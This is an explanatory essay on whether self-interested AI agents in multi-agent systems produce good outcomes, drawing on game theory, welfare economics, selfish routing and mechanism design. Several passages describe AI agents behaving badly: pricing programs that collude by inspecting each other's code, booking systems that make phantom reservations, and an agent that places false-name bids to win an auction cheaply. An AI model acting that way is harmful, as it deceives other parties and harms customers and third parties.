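# Whether self-interested objectives in multi-agent AI systems lead to good or harmful outcomes

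## What counts as a self-interested agent and a good outcome

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI agents, which are programs that choose actions to pursue a goal, affect one another's results. Examples include pricing programs on the same online marketplace and assistants that book restaurant tables for different customers. Many of these agents have a self-interested objective, meaning a goal that counts only the payoff of the agent itself or of the person or firm it acts for. Whether interactions among many such agents go well is disputed. Economists since Adam Smith have looked for the conditions under which self-interest benefits everyone. AI safety researchers tend to start with the opposite case, in which agents can each act rationally and still produce an outcome that none of them wants. The AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* opens with this case.

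Examples of self-interest leading to good outcomes and to harmful ones are both easy to find. The economics textbook chapter *Unit 8 Supply and demand*, from CORE Econ, describes three firms that sell an identical good, which costs $1 per unit to make. If all three charge $4, customers buy 60 units and each firm earns $60. A firm that drops its price to $2 while the others stay at $4 takes the whole market, sells 72 units and earns $72. The others must match that price or sell nothing, and when all three charge $2, each earns only $24. Competition has removed most of the owners' profit and halved the price customers pay.

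Fishers sharing a lake are another standard example, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also uses. Each fisher keeps their whole catch, but all of them share the loss equally when the stock shrinks. Suppose there are ten fishers, and each extra tonne caught today reduces the future catch by two tonnes. A fisher who catches an extra tonne gains that tonne and loses only a fifth of a tonne later, so they go ahead. The other nine do the same, and the lake empties. The fishers behave just as the firms did, but here the customers lose too, because there are soon no fish to buy.

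### The prisoner's dilemma

We can introduce most of the vocabulary with just the three firms. The table shows one firm's profit at each price it might charge. The middle row follows from the same sales figures.

| What the other two firms charge | Profit at $4 | Profit at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $4 | $60 | $72 |
| One charges $4, the other $2 | $0 | $36 |
| Both charge $2 | $0 | $24 |

The low price pays more in every row, so it is a dominant strategy. When all three firms charge $2, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. A firm that went back to $4 by itself would sell nothing. In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) suggest testing for an equilibrium by having all the players announce their strategies at the same time and seeing whether any of them wants to reconsider.

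An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. The three firms' low-price outcome is not Pareto efficient, since each would get $60 instead of $24 if all three cooperated. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff from defecting alone, R the reward for joint cooperation, P the result of joint defection and S the payoff of the lone cooperator. For the firms these are 72, 60, 24 and 0. The wider term "social dilemma" covers any situation, including the lake, in which each of any number of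 agents gains by defecting but all are worse off when all defect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that agents who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may each achieve less than if they had held back. Two relief charities bidding against each other for the same lorries are in much the same position as the firms.

Small changes to the game can reverse the result. With only two firms in CORE Econ's market, each earns $90 at the high price and would earn $72 by undercutting, so the high price is stable. The low price is also stable, because a firm that raised its price alone would lose all its customers. Equally self-interested firms could therefore settle at either price. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that interacting systems usually have several equilibria, which can differ sharply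 in total welfare and in who gets it.

Economists Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff explain on Econlib that in a repeated game, a player who expects retaliation may prefer to cooperate. In the three-firm market, a price cut earns a firm an extra $12 once, but each later round at low prices costs it $36. One round of punishment would be enough to deter the cut, provided that the firm cares about the next round and its rivals can see the cut.

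### Selfish agents and loyal agents of selfish people

"Self-interested" covers two different kinds of program. One pursues its own payoff, such as a score left over from its training, at the expense of the person it works for. The other has no interests of its own and faithfully serves its principal, the person or firm it acts for, who cares about nobody else. A pricing program that charges customers as much as they will pay, on its firm's instructions, is of the second kind. Calling it "misaligned" is unhelpful without saying with whom, because its goal matches the firm's and conflicts with the customers'.

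Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) turn this into a formal distinction in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent. Only the agents act, but their actions determine two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beach road, minus a congestion penalty if both cars choose the same road, which is 3 on the autobahn and 2 on the beach road. Each car scores higher on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3 each. If they had split, they would have scored 6 and 2, a higher total. Their passengers, whose preferences differ from the cars' scoring, get 2 and 3. If the first car had taken the beach road, which its passenger prefers, the passengers would have got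 4 and 6.

Two separate things went wrong on that trip. The first car did not do what its passenger wanted, which is a failure of control. The cars also crowded onto one road when their joint score would have been higher apart, which is a failure of cooperation. Either failure can come from goals or from a lack of ability:

| | Goals differ | Ability falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Control (an agent and its principal) | The car favours the autobahn, its passenger the beach | The car looks for its passenger's best route and miscalculates |
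| Cooperation (the agents with one another) | Each car wants the autobahn to itself | The cars cannot plan or communicate well enough to split up |

Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment, individual capability and group capability separately to distinguish their effects. Alignment is the similarity between two sets of preferences once both are on a common scale. An agent's capability is where its payoff falls between the worst and the best it could get, given what the others do. A group's capability is where its total payoff falls between that of its worst equilibrium and the highest total it could reach.

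In the example, a loyal first car would have fixed the passengers' problem, but only by luck. Sourbut and colleagues prove that there are games with two players and two actions in which every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and plays without error, yet the only equilibrium leaves the principals with close to the lowest welfare possible. They also prove that in games with many actions, this can happen even as the agents' goals become almost identical to each other. These existence proofs show that loyal agents are not sufficient for a good result, but they don't show how often real situations look like this. In simulations on small random games, the principals did better as each of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to how easy coordination is when a game has only about ten outcomes.

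### Who is counted

Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma benefits the players, but whether it benefits anyone else depends on the case. The police, for example, would rather the prisoners did not cooperate. In a market, the buyers are also affected, and CORE Econ points out that its payoff table for the three firms leaves them out. Its sales figures allow a rough correction. When the price falls from $4 to $2, the owners together lose $108 of profit. Buyers save $120 on the 60 units they would have bought anyway and gain a little more on the 12 extra units, so the total rises by at least $12. Dixit and Nalebuff write for Econlib that collusion generally costs consumers more than it earns the firms, so a firm that cheats on a price-fixing agreement often helps the rest of society.

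Counting the buyers also changes the efficiency comparison. When only the firms counted, $2 was Pareto inefficient because returning to $4 would have been a Pareto improvement. It no longer is, because it would hurt the buyers. Moving from $4 to $2 would hurt the owners, so unless the buyers compensate them, the Pareto test cannot rank the two prices, though they can still be ranked by total welfare.

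A total ignores distribution. It treats a dollar as equally valuable whoever holds it, so a reader who cares whether the buyers are poorer than the owners needs to know more than that the total rose by $12. Better agents do not solve this problem. Sourbut and colleagues show that perfectly capable agents, each perfectly aligned with its own principal, will reach an outcome that is Pareto efficient for the principals but may not maximize their total, because the agents' scores may give one principal more weight than an outside observer would.

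Then there are people who are neither players nor customers. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who has no part in the decision and is not paid for it. Suppose that each unit the three firms make does $4 of damage to residents downstream. The 12 extra units sold at the low price are worth at most $36 more to buyers and sellers than they cost to make, and they do $48 of damage. Price competition, which looked beneficial a moment ago, now lowers the total. (A price cut also costs rival firms money without their consent, but the buyers pocket much of what the rivals lose, and economists usually set such effects apart from pollution for that reason.)

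Sourbut and colleagues treat the game between AI agents as a stand-in for the game between their principals, which is the one that matters. Hammond and colleagues refer to the "welfare" of a group of agents, but they mean only how far the agents achieve their objectives. When language models play a game for points on no one's behalf, a high joint score is evidence about their behaviour, but it would be odd to count it as a benefit in itself.

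### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the ways groups of agents fail by whether the agents share a goal and whether we want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act on it together. In a small experiment included in the report, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule that they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The result illustrates that competent agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate, but it is weak evidence of how common such failures will be, because the researchers built in the conflicting rules.

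In this scheme, conflict is any outcome that is not Pareto efficient among agents whose goals partly overlap and partly diverge. This definition is much broader than the everyday one and includes the empty lake as well as wars and lawsuits. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in 2027 when three rival booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and people go without dinner while tables in "full" restaurants stand empty. This requires no malfunction, because every system does what its designers asked.

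Collusion is undesirable cooperation, usually at the expense of people outside the group. The standard example is sellers cooperating to keep prices high.

The labels depend on who is counted. If only the three firms count, the $2 price is a case of conflict and the $4 price resolves it, but if the buyers count too, the $4 price is collusion. Definitions of "cooperation" also differ. Trivedi and colleagues define it as the process by which a whole society settles on good equilibria, and allow that this process may include competition between individuals. A price war could therefore qualify as cooperation, though in ordinary game theory it is defection.

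The three failures may also respond differently to progress in AI. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same improvement in conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' incentives and could get worse as the agents become more capable. This forecast is plausible, since a more skilled fisher with the same incentive to overfish would empty the lake sooner.

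### What different kinds of evidence can show

An economist can use a model to establish what follows from a given set of payoffs. In the model, three firms are certain to undercut one another if their goods are identical, only two prices are possible and they meet once. Changing any of these assumptions requires a new argument. An equilibrium is also not necessarily a forecast. With two firms there are two equilibria, the mathematics alone does not select one, and the firms may reach neither. Holt and Roth report that people move quickly to the equilibrium in some laboratory games, but that it remains a poor predictor in others. People often cooperate to some extent in prisoner's dilemmas, though cooperation tends to be hard to sustain. These results come from human players, and there is no strong reason to assume that a language model or a learning algorithm will depart from equilibrium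 in the same direction.

Experimenters can set the payoffs, change one thing at a time and watch what the agents do. Their results sometimes overturn a settled belief. Economists used to think that efficient competitive prices required a very large number of well-informed traders. Holt and Roth describe how Vernon Smith's experiments produced such prices with surprisingly few traders, none of whom knew the others' costs or values. The weakness of experiments is that the experimenter also chooses the game. Hammond and colleagues list further problems with tests of AI systems, including the gap between test tasks and real use, and contamination, where the test material was already in the model's training data. For example, the prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a language model that cooperates in it may be repeating what it has read rather than responding to the incentives.

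Field data come from firms with real money at stake, but they are harder to interpret because an outside observer seldom knows what objective a company gave its software, what its costs were, or what prices would have been without the software. If petrol stations adopt pricing programs and their margins then rise, the programs may have learned to avoid price wars, or the stations that bought them may have been different to begin with. Researchers need a credible comparison group to distinguish these explanations. Field data are still the best source of evidence on harm to third parties, because a payoff table includes only the people its author thought of.

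## When competitive markets of self-interested agents are efficient

Adam Smith made the best-known case for self-interest in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). In a passage on import tariffs, he described a merchant who invests at home for his own security and profit and, guided by "an invisible hand", raises the nation's income without intending to. Smith claimed only that people who pursue their own interest "frequently" help society more than when they mean to.

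### Prices and scattered knowledge

No single person knows all the facts an economy depends on. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the example of a shipper who earns his living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. He knows which ship has space this week. A central planner would struggle to use that fact, because it goes out of date quickly and official statistics lump together ships that differ in location and quality.

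Hayek argued that prices get around much of this problem. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes more expensive. Companies that make cans use less of it, and they don't need to know why the price rose. Some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too, so the people who use those also economize. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although only a handful know the cause.

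Hayek added that these adjustments are probably never perfect. He also distrusted the mathematical economics of his day, which assumed that people already had the relevant knowledge and so, in his view, skipped the main problem. The first welfare theorem belongs to the tradition he was criticizing. It applies to a market already in equilibrium and does not explain how prices reach that point.

### The first welfare theorem

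Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave the theorem its modern form in the early 1950s. It is about competitive equilibrium, meaning a set of prices at which every consumer buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, every firm picks its most profitable output, and supply equals demand. Any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient if four assumptions hold:

- Price-taking: every buyer and seller treats prices as fixed, because none of them is large enough to move them.
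- Complete markets: everything people care about has a price, and they know what they are buying.
- No externalities: each person's satisfaction depends only on their own bundle, and each firm's output only on its own inputs.
- Local nonsatiation: for any bundle, there is a slightly different one that the consumer would like better, so nobody ever has enough of everything.

The proof is short. Suppose Ann brings ten apples to market and Ben brings five loaves. At $1 an apple and $2 a loaf, each has $10 to spend, and they trade until each has the best bundle that $10 can buy. No rearrangement of the apples and loaves can then make Ann better off without making Ben worse off. Ann's new bundle would have to cost more than $10, or she would have bought it already. Ben's would have to cost at least $10, because if an equally good bundle cost less, he could have used the change to buy a slightly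 better one. Together the new bundles would cost more than $20, which is impossible because they contain the same ten apples and five loaves, worth exactly $20.

The general version has the same steps. Let p be the list of prices, xᵢ the bundle consumer i buys, yⱼ what firm j produces (with inputs counted as negative) and e everyone's combined starting goods. A bundle x costs p·x. Consumers own the firms, so their total spending equals the value of the starting goods plus profits: Σp·xᵢ = p·e + Σp·yⱼ. Suppose some other plan, with bundles x′ᵢ and production y′ⱼ, made somebody better off and nobody worse off.

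1. For anyone who is better off, p·x′ᵢ > p·xᵢ. Otherwise they would have bought x′ᵢ.
2. For everyone else, p·x′ᵢ ≥ p·xᵢ, by local nonsatiation.
3. Adding these up gives Σp·x′ᵢ > p·e + Σp·yⱼ.
4. The firms were already making as much profit as they could, so Σp·yⱼ ≥ Σp·y′ⱼ, and therefore Σp·x′ᵢ > p·e + Σp·y′ⱼ.
5. But the plan can only hand out goods that exist, so Σx′ᵢ = e + Σy′ⱼ, and the two sides of step 4 must be equal. This is a contradiction.

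The agents in this proof only have to choose what they like best at the going prices. They don't have to be kind or human. The proof doesn't show that an equilibrium exists, that there is only one, or that real traders would find it.

### How the assumptions fail

A seller with market power can choose its price. If a single firm owned the whole of CORE Econ's three-firm market, it would charge $4 and sell 60 units for a profit of $180, because charging $2 would sell 72 units but earn only $72. Each unit costs $1 to make, so selling just the extra 12 units at $2 would benefit the firm and the buyers and hurt nobody. The $4 outcome is therefore not Pareto efficient, but the firm won't sell those extra units if it has to charge everyone the same price. Sellers who collude create the same loss.

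Step 1 fails when there are externalities. If smoke from Ben's oven blows through Ann's window, she would be better off if he baked less, even with the same apples and loaves. An improvement for her therefore need not cost more at market prices. Followers of the economist Ronald Coase argue that the two could settle this themselves, with Ann paying Ben to bake less or Ben paying Ann to put up with the smoke. Joseph Farrell replied in 1987 that such bargaining can fail when neither side knows how much the outcome matters to the other.

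Nonsatiation is usually a safe assumption for people but may not be for software. A purchasing program whose only goal is to obtain 500 chairs has no use for anything else once it has them. It might keep warehouse space that another firm needs because it gains nothing by giving the space up.

Hidden information is a problem in far more markets. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, found that when information is imperfect, equilibria are rarely even "constrained" Pareto efficient. A market fails this weaker standard only if a government that knows no more than the traders could still make somebody better off without making anyone else worse off. Greenwald and Stiglitz concluded that some tax could almost always do this.

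Car insurers, for example, can't watch how much each customer drinks, so heavy drinkers and sober drivers may pay similar premiums, and every drunken crash raises premiums for both. A small tax on alcohol costs drinkers little, prevents some crashes and lowers premiums. If the government returns the revenue, everyone may be better off.

Stiglitz (1991), in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*, treats the result as a reason to reassess the welfare theorems. It is a serious problem for anyone who cites the first theorem as proof that real markets can't be improved. But Hayek's argument applies to governments too, because the facts needed to set the right tax are scattered among drivers, bars and insurers. Greenwald and Stiglitz suggest that readily observable indicators could sometimes guide the choice. Their theorem establishes that an improvement exists, but not that a real government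 would find it.

### Efficiency without fairness

Suppose Ann owns all the apples and loaves, and Ben has nothing to trade. They don't trade, and Ben goes hungry. The outcome is still Pareto efficient, because feeding Ben would leave Ann with less food. A worker with no savings, whose only asset is labour that a machine now does more cheaply, is in nearly the same position as Ben.

Economists often respond with the second welfare theorem. Under stronger conditions, including the absence of economies of scale, any Pareto efficient outcome can be a competitive equilibrium if the government first redistributes what people own. It could give Ben half the bread and then let the two of them trade. But these transfers must not depend on behaviour that people can change. An income tax depends on how much people work, and they may respond by working less. Governments rarely know enough about individuals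 to design transfers that avoid this problem.

### The price of anarchy

An inefficient outcome may fall short of the best one by 1% or by 90%. In 1999, Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed measuring the gap by dividing the total cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest total cost that a planner could reach. Papadimitriou named this ratio the price of anarchy two years later, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019). A value of 1 means that the worst equilibrium has the same total cost as the planner's best outcome, and a value of 2 means that it has twice that cost.

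The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, and *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) presents a modern version. Many drivers want to get from a suburb to a city. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes an hour if everybody uses it, half an hour if half do, and so on in proportion.

| Share of drivers on the short road | Time on the short road | Time on the long road | Average time |
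|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| 75% | 45 min | 60 min | 48.75 min |
| 50% | 30 min | 60 min | 45 min |
| 25% | 15 min | 60 min | 48.75 min |

The short road never takes more than an hour, and takes less if anyone goes the long way, so every driver chooses it and the average trip is an hour. If a share x of them took the short road, the average would be x·x + (1 − x)·1 hours, which is lowest, at 45 minutes, when x is one half. The price of anarchy is therefore 60/45, or 4/3. Nobody is worse off under the even split, but it won't last if drivers choose freely, because anyone on the long road could save half an hour by switching. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, think that real city traffic is probably closer to the selfish pattern than to the best one.

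The cause is an externality. One more driver on the short road spends x hours there and also delays everyone already on it by a total of another x hours. Drivers ignore the delay they cause others, so a toll has to charge them for it. At the best split this delay is half an hour, so the toll should be the amount a driver would pay to avoid a half-hour delay. Counting the toll as time, the short road then takes x + ½ hours and the long road takes 1 hour, and these are equal when exactly half the drivers take each. Roughgarden gives a rule for setting tolls that make the optimum an equilibrium in any network. The toll on each road is the amount of traffic on it multiplied by the rate at which its delay grows with traffic, both measured at the optimum.

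Drivers might still object to the toll. Those on the short road now drive for 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30, and those on the long road still drive for an hour. No driver is better off than before, because the whole gain goes to whoever collects the toll. If the authority returns the money in equal shares, each driver gets the equivalent of 15 minutes. The example also assumes that everyone values time equally, but Roughgarden reports that later researchers have extended the result to drivers who weigh time and money differently.

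In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved that 4/3 is the highest possible ratio in a network of any size or shape, provided that each road's delay is a fixed time plus a constant multiple of its traffic, and that each driver is a negligible part of the total. The proof builds up the best routing in two stages. Let C be the total travel time when every driver is selfish.

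1. Halve the selfish traffic on every road. With linear delays, this turns out to be the best way to route half the drivers, and it costs at least C/4.
2. Add the other half of the drivers. At this point, the full cost of one more driver, including the delay to others, is at least what a driver spent in the original selfish pattern, so this costs at least C/2.

Even the best routing therefore costs at least ¾C, and C can be at most 4/3 of the best.

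The result depends heavily on delays being linear, but many roads flow freely until they are nearly full and then jam. If the short road takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x, selfish drivers still all take it and still need an hour. A planner who sent about 21% of them the long way would cut the average to 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. Roughgarden and Tardos show that the price of anarchy has no upper limit as the power rises. Transport researchers often use fourth-power curves, for which Roughgarden puts the worst case at about 2.15. The limit for linear delays also rises, from 4/3 to 2.5, if each player controls an equal block of traffic that must all take one route. This could matter if a few companies end up routing most of the cars.

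Giving selfish drivers more options can hurt them. In Braess's paradox, drivers choose between two routes, each with one stretch that always takes an hour and another that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. Drivers split evenly, so a trip takes 90 minutes. Engineers then build an instant link that lets drivers use both x-hour stretches and skip the one-hour stretches. Every driver switches to the new route, so each x-hour stretch takes a full hour and the trip takes two hours.

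These are worst cases, and ordinary traffic may be much better. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) models the Sioux Falls road network using standard delay curves. The price of anarchy was 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, rose above 1 in heavier traffic, and fell back towards 1 as traffic became heavier still. But in an artificial three-road network from the same paper, selfish routing is inefficient at every level of traffic.

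### AI agents as buyers and sellers

Programs that trade for people could bring markets closer to the theorem's assumptions or take them further away. Hadfield and Koh (2025) discuss both possibilities in *An Economy of AI Agents*. Their chapter mainly lists open questions for economists, and much of it is speculative because researchers still have few tests of how AI agents behave in groups.

The most likely improvement is easier comparison shopping. A person buying a kettle might check three shops, while an agent could check hundreds, which would leave each shop with less power over its price. Agents may also choose more consistently than people do. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behaved much like the rational consumers in economics textbooks, though they also cite work that disputes whether the models have stable preferences. Within firms, designers could in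 principle build agents that don't shirk, which would remove a long-standing problem of hidden information.

Agents might also be able to read one another's source code. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, an agent could then follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". If both agents use this rule, both cooperate, and neither can gain by changing its program. Human players can't make such a commitment credible so easily. This kind of cooperation helps the agents but can harm others. For example, three pricing programs could use the same rule to keep their prices at $4, which would benefit the sellers at their customers' expense.

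A more basic problem is that agents' goals are opaque. Developers train today's agents rather than writing out their goals, so, as Hadfield and Koh put it, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The first welfare theorem guarantees efficiency only with respect to the preferences behind the purchases. If a shopping agent is slightly wrong about what its principal likes, the market can be efficient by the agent's standards and still deliver the wrong goods.

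Such errors can also distort prices, which would undermine Hayek's argument. According to Hadfield and Koh, prices escape this distortion if each consumer is too small to affect the price and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose that 10,000 agents each order one unit too many or one too few, at random. Their total order will typically be off by about 100 units. If all 10,000 are copies of one program and make the same mistake, the total will be off by 10,000. People make correlated mistakes too, but they aren't copies of one another. Companies can sell the same agent to millions of customers, so copying is a serious worry.

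Consumers can sometimes benefit from their agents' mistakes. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh in which the gap between what people want and what their agents choose pushes prices down, and consumers can gain overall despite the losses from the errors. For example, an agent that refuses to pay high prices will sometimes fail to buy things its owner wanted, but sellers may respond by charging everyone less.

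AI agents could also make price-taking less realistic by letting firms grow larger. Firms are limited in size partly because people communicate slowly and need supervision. AI agents can share information almost instantly, and a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. If producing more also generates data that makes the agents better, costs fall as the firm grows, and the largest firm's advantage grows. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which falling organizational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialized firms into one with a few giants operating across many industries. Easy comparison shopping would do little for customers if only one or two sellers remained.

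Bargaining could also go wrong if people can choose their agents' preferences. A negotiator who is less desperate for a deal usually gets a better one, so each person has a reason to send an agent tougher than themselves. If both agents insist on 60% of the gains, they reach no deal, even though both people would have accepted half.

Finally, the theorem assumes that people can own property and that contracts are enforced. AI agents currently lack the identity and registration systems that make this possible for people and companies. One option that Hadfield and Koh consider is to register every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for its actions. But courts are often reluctant to hold people liable for what they could not foresee or control, and an instruction as broad as "go make $1 million" allows many actions that the person giving it would not foresee. Another option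 is to let agents sue and be sued in their own names, as corporations can, but they would then need their own assets for a court to seize. Reputation could also help, since traders can avoid an agent with a history of broken contracts, but without secure records an agent might be able to erase or falsify that history.

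## Designing rules under which self-interest serves a common goal

A road toll can make selfish drivers spread efficiently across routes, but someone has to work out the right toll. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose such rules. *Mechanism Design* (Maskin, 2007) calls it the "engineering" side of economic theory. Economists usually start with an existing institution and try to predict its results, whereas a mechanism designer starts with a desired result and looks for rules that will produce it when everyone pursues their own interest.

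The designer's main problem is that people have reasons to hide what they know. If residents will share the cost of a bridge according to how much each values it, they will all claim that they hardly need it. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's reports or actions into an outcome and payments. It is incentive compatible if telling the truth is each person's best strategy.

The revelation principle means that designers only need to search among incentive compatible mechanisms, in which reporting truthfully is an equilibrium. Suppose two firms haggle in some complicated way that has an equilibrium. An organizer could instead ask each firm for its true valuation, work out what each would have done in the haggling, and carry out the result. A firm that gained by lying to the organizer would also have gained by haggling differently, so the haggling would not have been in equilibrium.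 So if no truthful mechanism can reach a goal, no mechanism can. But a mechanism with one good equilibrium may also have bad ones. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), auctions in which buyers and sellers both name prices tend to have many equilibria, some with very little trade.

### Second-price auctions

In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, show that this rule can give the item to a bidder who values it less than a rival does. For example, a bidder who values the item at $100 might bid only $70, hoping to get it cheaply, and lose to a more cautious bidder who values it at $90 and bids $80.

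In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. This makes honest bidding a dominant strategy, meaning that a bidder can't do better than bidding what the item is worth to them, whatever anyone else bids.

- If r is below v, an honest bidder wins, pays r and gains v − r. Any other bid above r gives the same result, because the winner's own bid does not affect the price. A bid below r loses the item and the gain.
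- If r is above v, an honest bidder loses and pays nothing. Winning would take a bid above r, and the item would then cost more than it is worth.

If r equals v, the bidder gains nothing either way. Bidders therefore don't need to guess what their rivals will do, and the item goes to whoever values it most.

### Charging each agent for the loss it causes

Vickrey, Clarke and Groves extended the idea to auctions of several items and to many other group decisions. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG), everybody reports how much each possible outcome is worth to them, and the organizer picks the outcome with the highest total. Each participant then pays the loss that their presence causes the others. If vⱼ(k) is the value that participant j reports for outcome k, and k\* is the chosen outcome, participant i pays

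maxₖ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(k) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(k\*).

This is the most that the others could have had without i, minus what they actually get. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, give an example with two items, A and B:

| | Value of A alone | Value of B alone | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Bidder 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

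The best allocation gives A to Bidder 1 and B to Bidder 3, for a total value of 14. Without Bidder 1, the best choice would be to give both items to Bidder 2, who values the pair at 12. With Bidder 1 present, the other bidders get a total value of 7, all of it from Bidder 3's item. Bidder 1 therefore pays 12 − 7 = 5, and Bidder 3 pays the same amount by the same reasoning.

The payment makes honesty each bidder's best strategy. A bidder ends up with their own value for the chosen outcome, plus the value the others report for it, minus an amount their own report cannot change. They therefore want the organizer to pick the outcome with the highest total value, which the organizer does if they report truthfully. A second-price auction is the case with one item, where the winner's presence keeps the runner-up from getting the item.

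Like a toll, the VCG payment makes people bear the costs they impose on others. A road authority has to estimate those costs, while the organizer of a VCG auction learns them from the bids.

### Why a buyer and a seller can fail to trade

The Academy illustrates a harder problem with a piano that Erika owns and Peter might buy. Suppose it is worth $300 to her and $700 to him, and neither knows the other's figure. Under VCG, Peter would pay $300, the lowest value he could have reported and still got the piano. Erika would receive $700, the highest value she could have reported and still sold it. Neither has any reason to lie, but the organizer has to cover the $400 difference, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

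Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no cleverer scheme can fix this. They assume that the two values are independent, that each could lie anywhere within some range, and that the ranges overlap. No mechanism can then meet all of these conditions in equilibrium:

- Efficient: the piano changes hands whenever Peter values it more than Erika does.
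- Voluntary: neither of them, knowing their own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- Balanced: no outsider puts in money.

The theorem holds even if honesty has to be best only when the other person is honest too, a weaker requirement than in a second-price auction.

Erika has a reason to ask for slightly more than the piano is worth to her, because she loses only the sales on which she would have made almost nothing and may get a better price on the rest. Peter has the same reason to offer slightly less than it is worth to him. Some deals that would have benefited both of them therefore fall through.

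Suppose Erika and Peter are each equally likely to value the piano at any amount from $0 to $1,000. Efficient trade would then need an average subsidy of $167. Without a subsidy, Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the best possible mechanism trades only if Peter values the piano at least $250 more than Erika does. A simple auction achieves this. Both name a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, Erika asks for two-thirds of her value plus $250, and Peter offers two-thirds of his plus $83. If the piano is worth $300 to her and $500 to him, she asks for $450, he offers $417, and they don't trade. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail this way, but they are the smaller ones, accounting for only 16% of the possible gains.

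The theorem does not hold for every set of possible values. If Erika's value can only be $1 or $4 and Peter's only $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 allows every worthwhile trade. But if there is even a small chance of any value in between, the theorem applies again. Better negotiators would not help, because the theorem already assumes that both sides reason perfectly. AI agents that could prove their principals' true valuations would remove the problem, but Peter would not want his agent to reveal that he would pay $700.

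### One bidder under two names

VCG is truthful only if each bidder submits one bid. Yokoo and colleagues studied what happens when a bidder can open several accounts. Suppose a rival values two items together at 10, an agent values the same pair at 6, and neither has any use for one item alone. If both bid honestly, the rival wins and pays 6. But if the agent bids 10 on the first item under one name and 10 on the second under another, its bids total 20 and it wins both items.

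The agent also pays nothing. Without the first name, the most value the other bidders could get is 10, either by giving the pair to the rival or by giving one item to the second name. With the first name present, the second name still gets its 10, so the calculation shows no loss to the others and the first name is charged nothing. The same applies to the second name. The rival does lose, but neither name is charged for that loss because the other name's bid matches the rival's. The items go to an agent that values them at 6 instead of a rival that values them at 10, and the seller's revenue falls from 6 to 0. The agent doesn't need to know what the rival would pay, because any bid of 10 or more on each item works as well.

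Yokoo and colleagues then proved that no auction of several items can both always be efficient and make a single honest bid every bidder's best strategy. The proof can reuse the bidders from the table above.

1. Bidders 1 and 3 should win. If Bidder 1 valued item A at slightly over 5 instead of 7, she should still win, and she could not be made to pay more than that. If the price were higher when she reports 7, she would report slightly over 5 instead. She therefore pays about 5 at most, and so does Bidder 3.
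2. Suppose Bidder 3 leaves, and Bidder 1 values each item at 7, or 14 for both. She should win both. The price can be at most about 10, since otherwise she would bid under two names and recreate step 1.
3. Suppose instead that she values each item at 5.50, or 11 for both. Bidder 2, who values the pair at 12, should now win. But Bidder 1 can claim to value each item at 7, win both for about 10 and come out ahead by lying.

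Some auctions resist false names. The simplest is to sell everything as one lot in a second-price auction, but then two people who want different items can't both get what they want. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, every false-name-proof auction of m items achieves at most 2/(m + 1) of the highest possible value in the worst case, or one-fifth with nine items.

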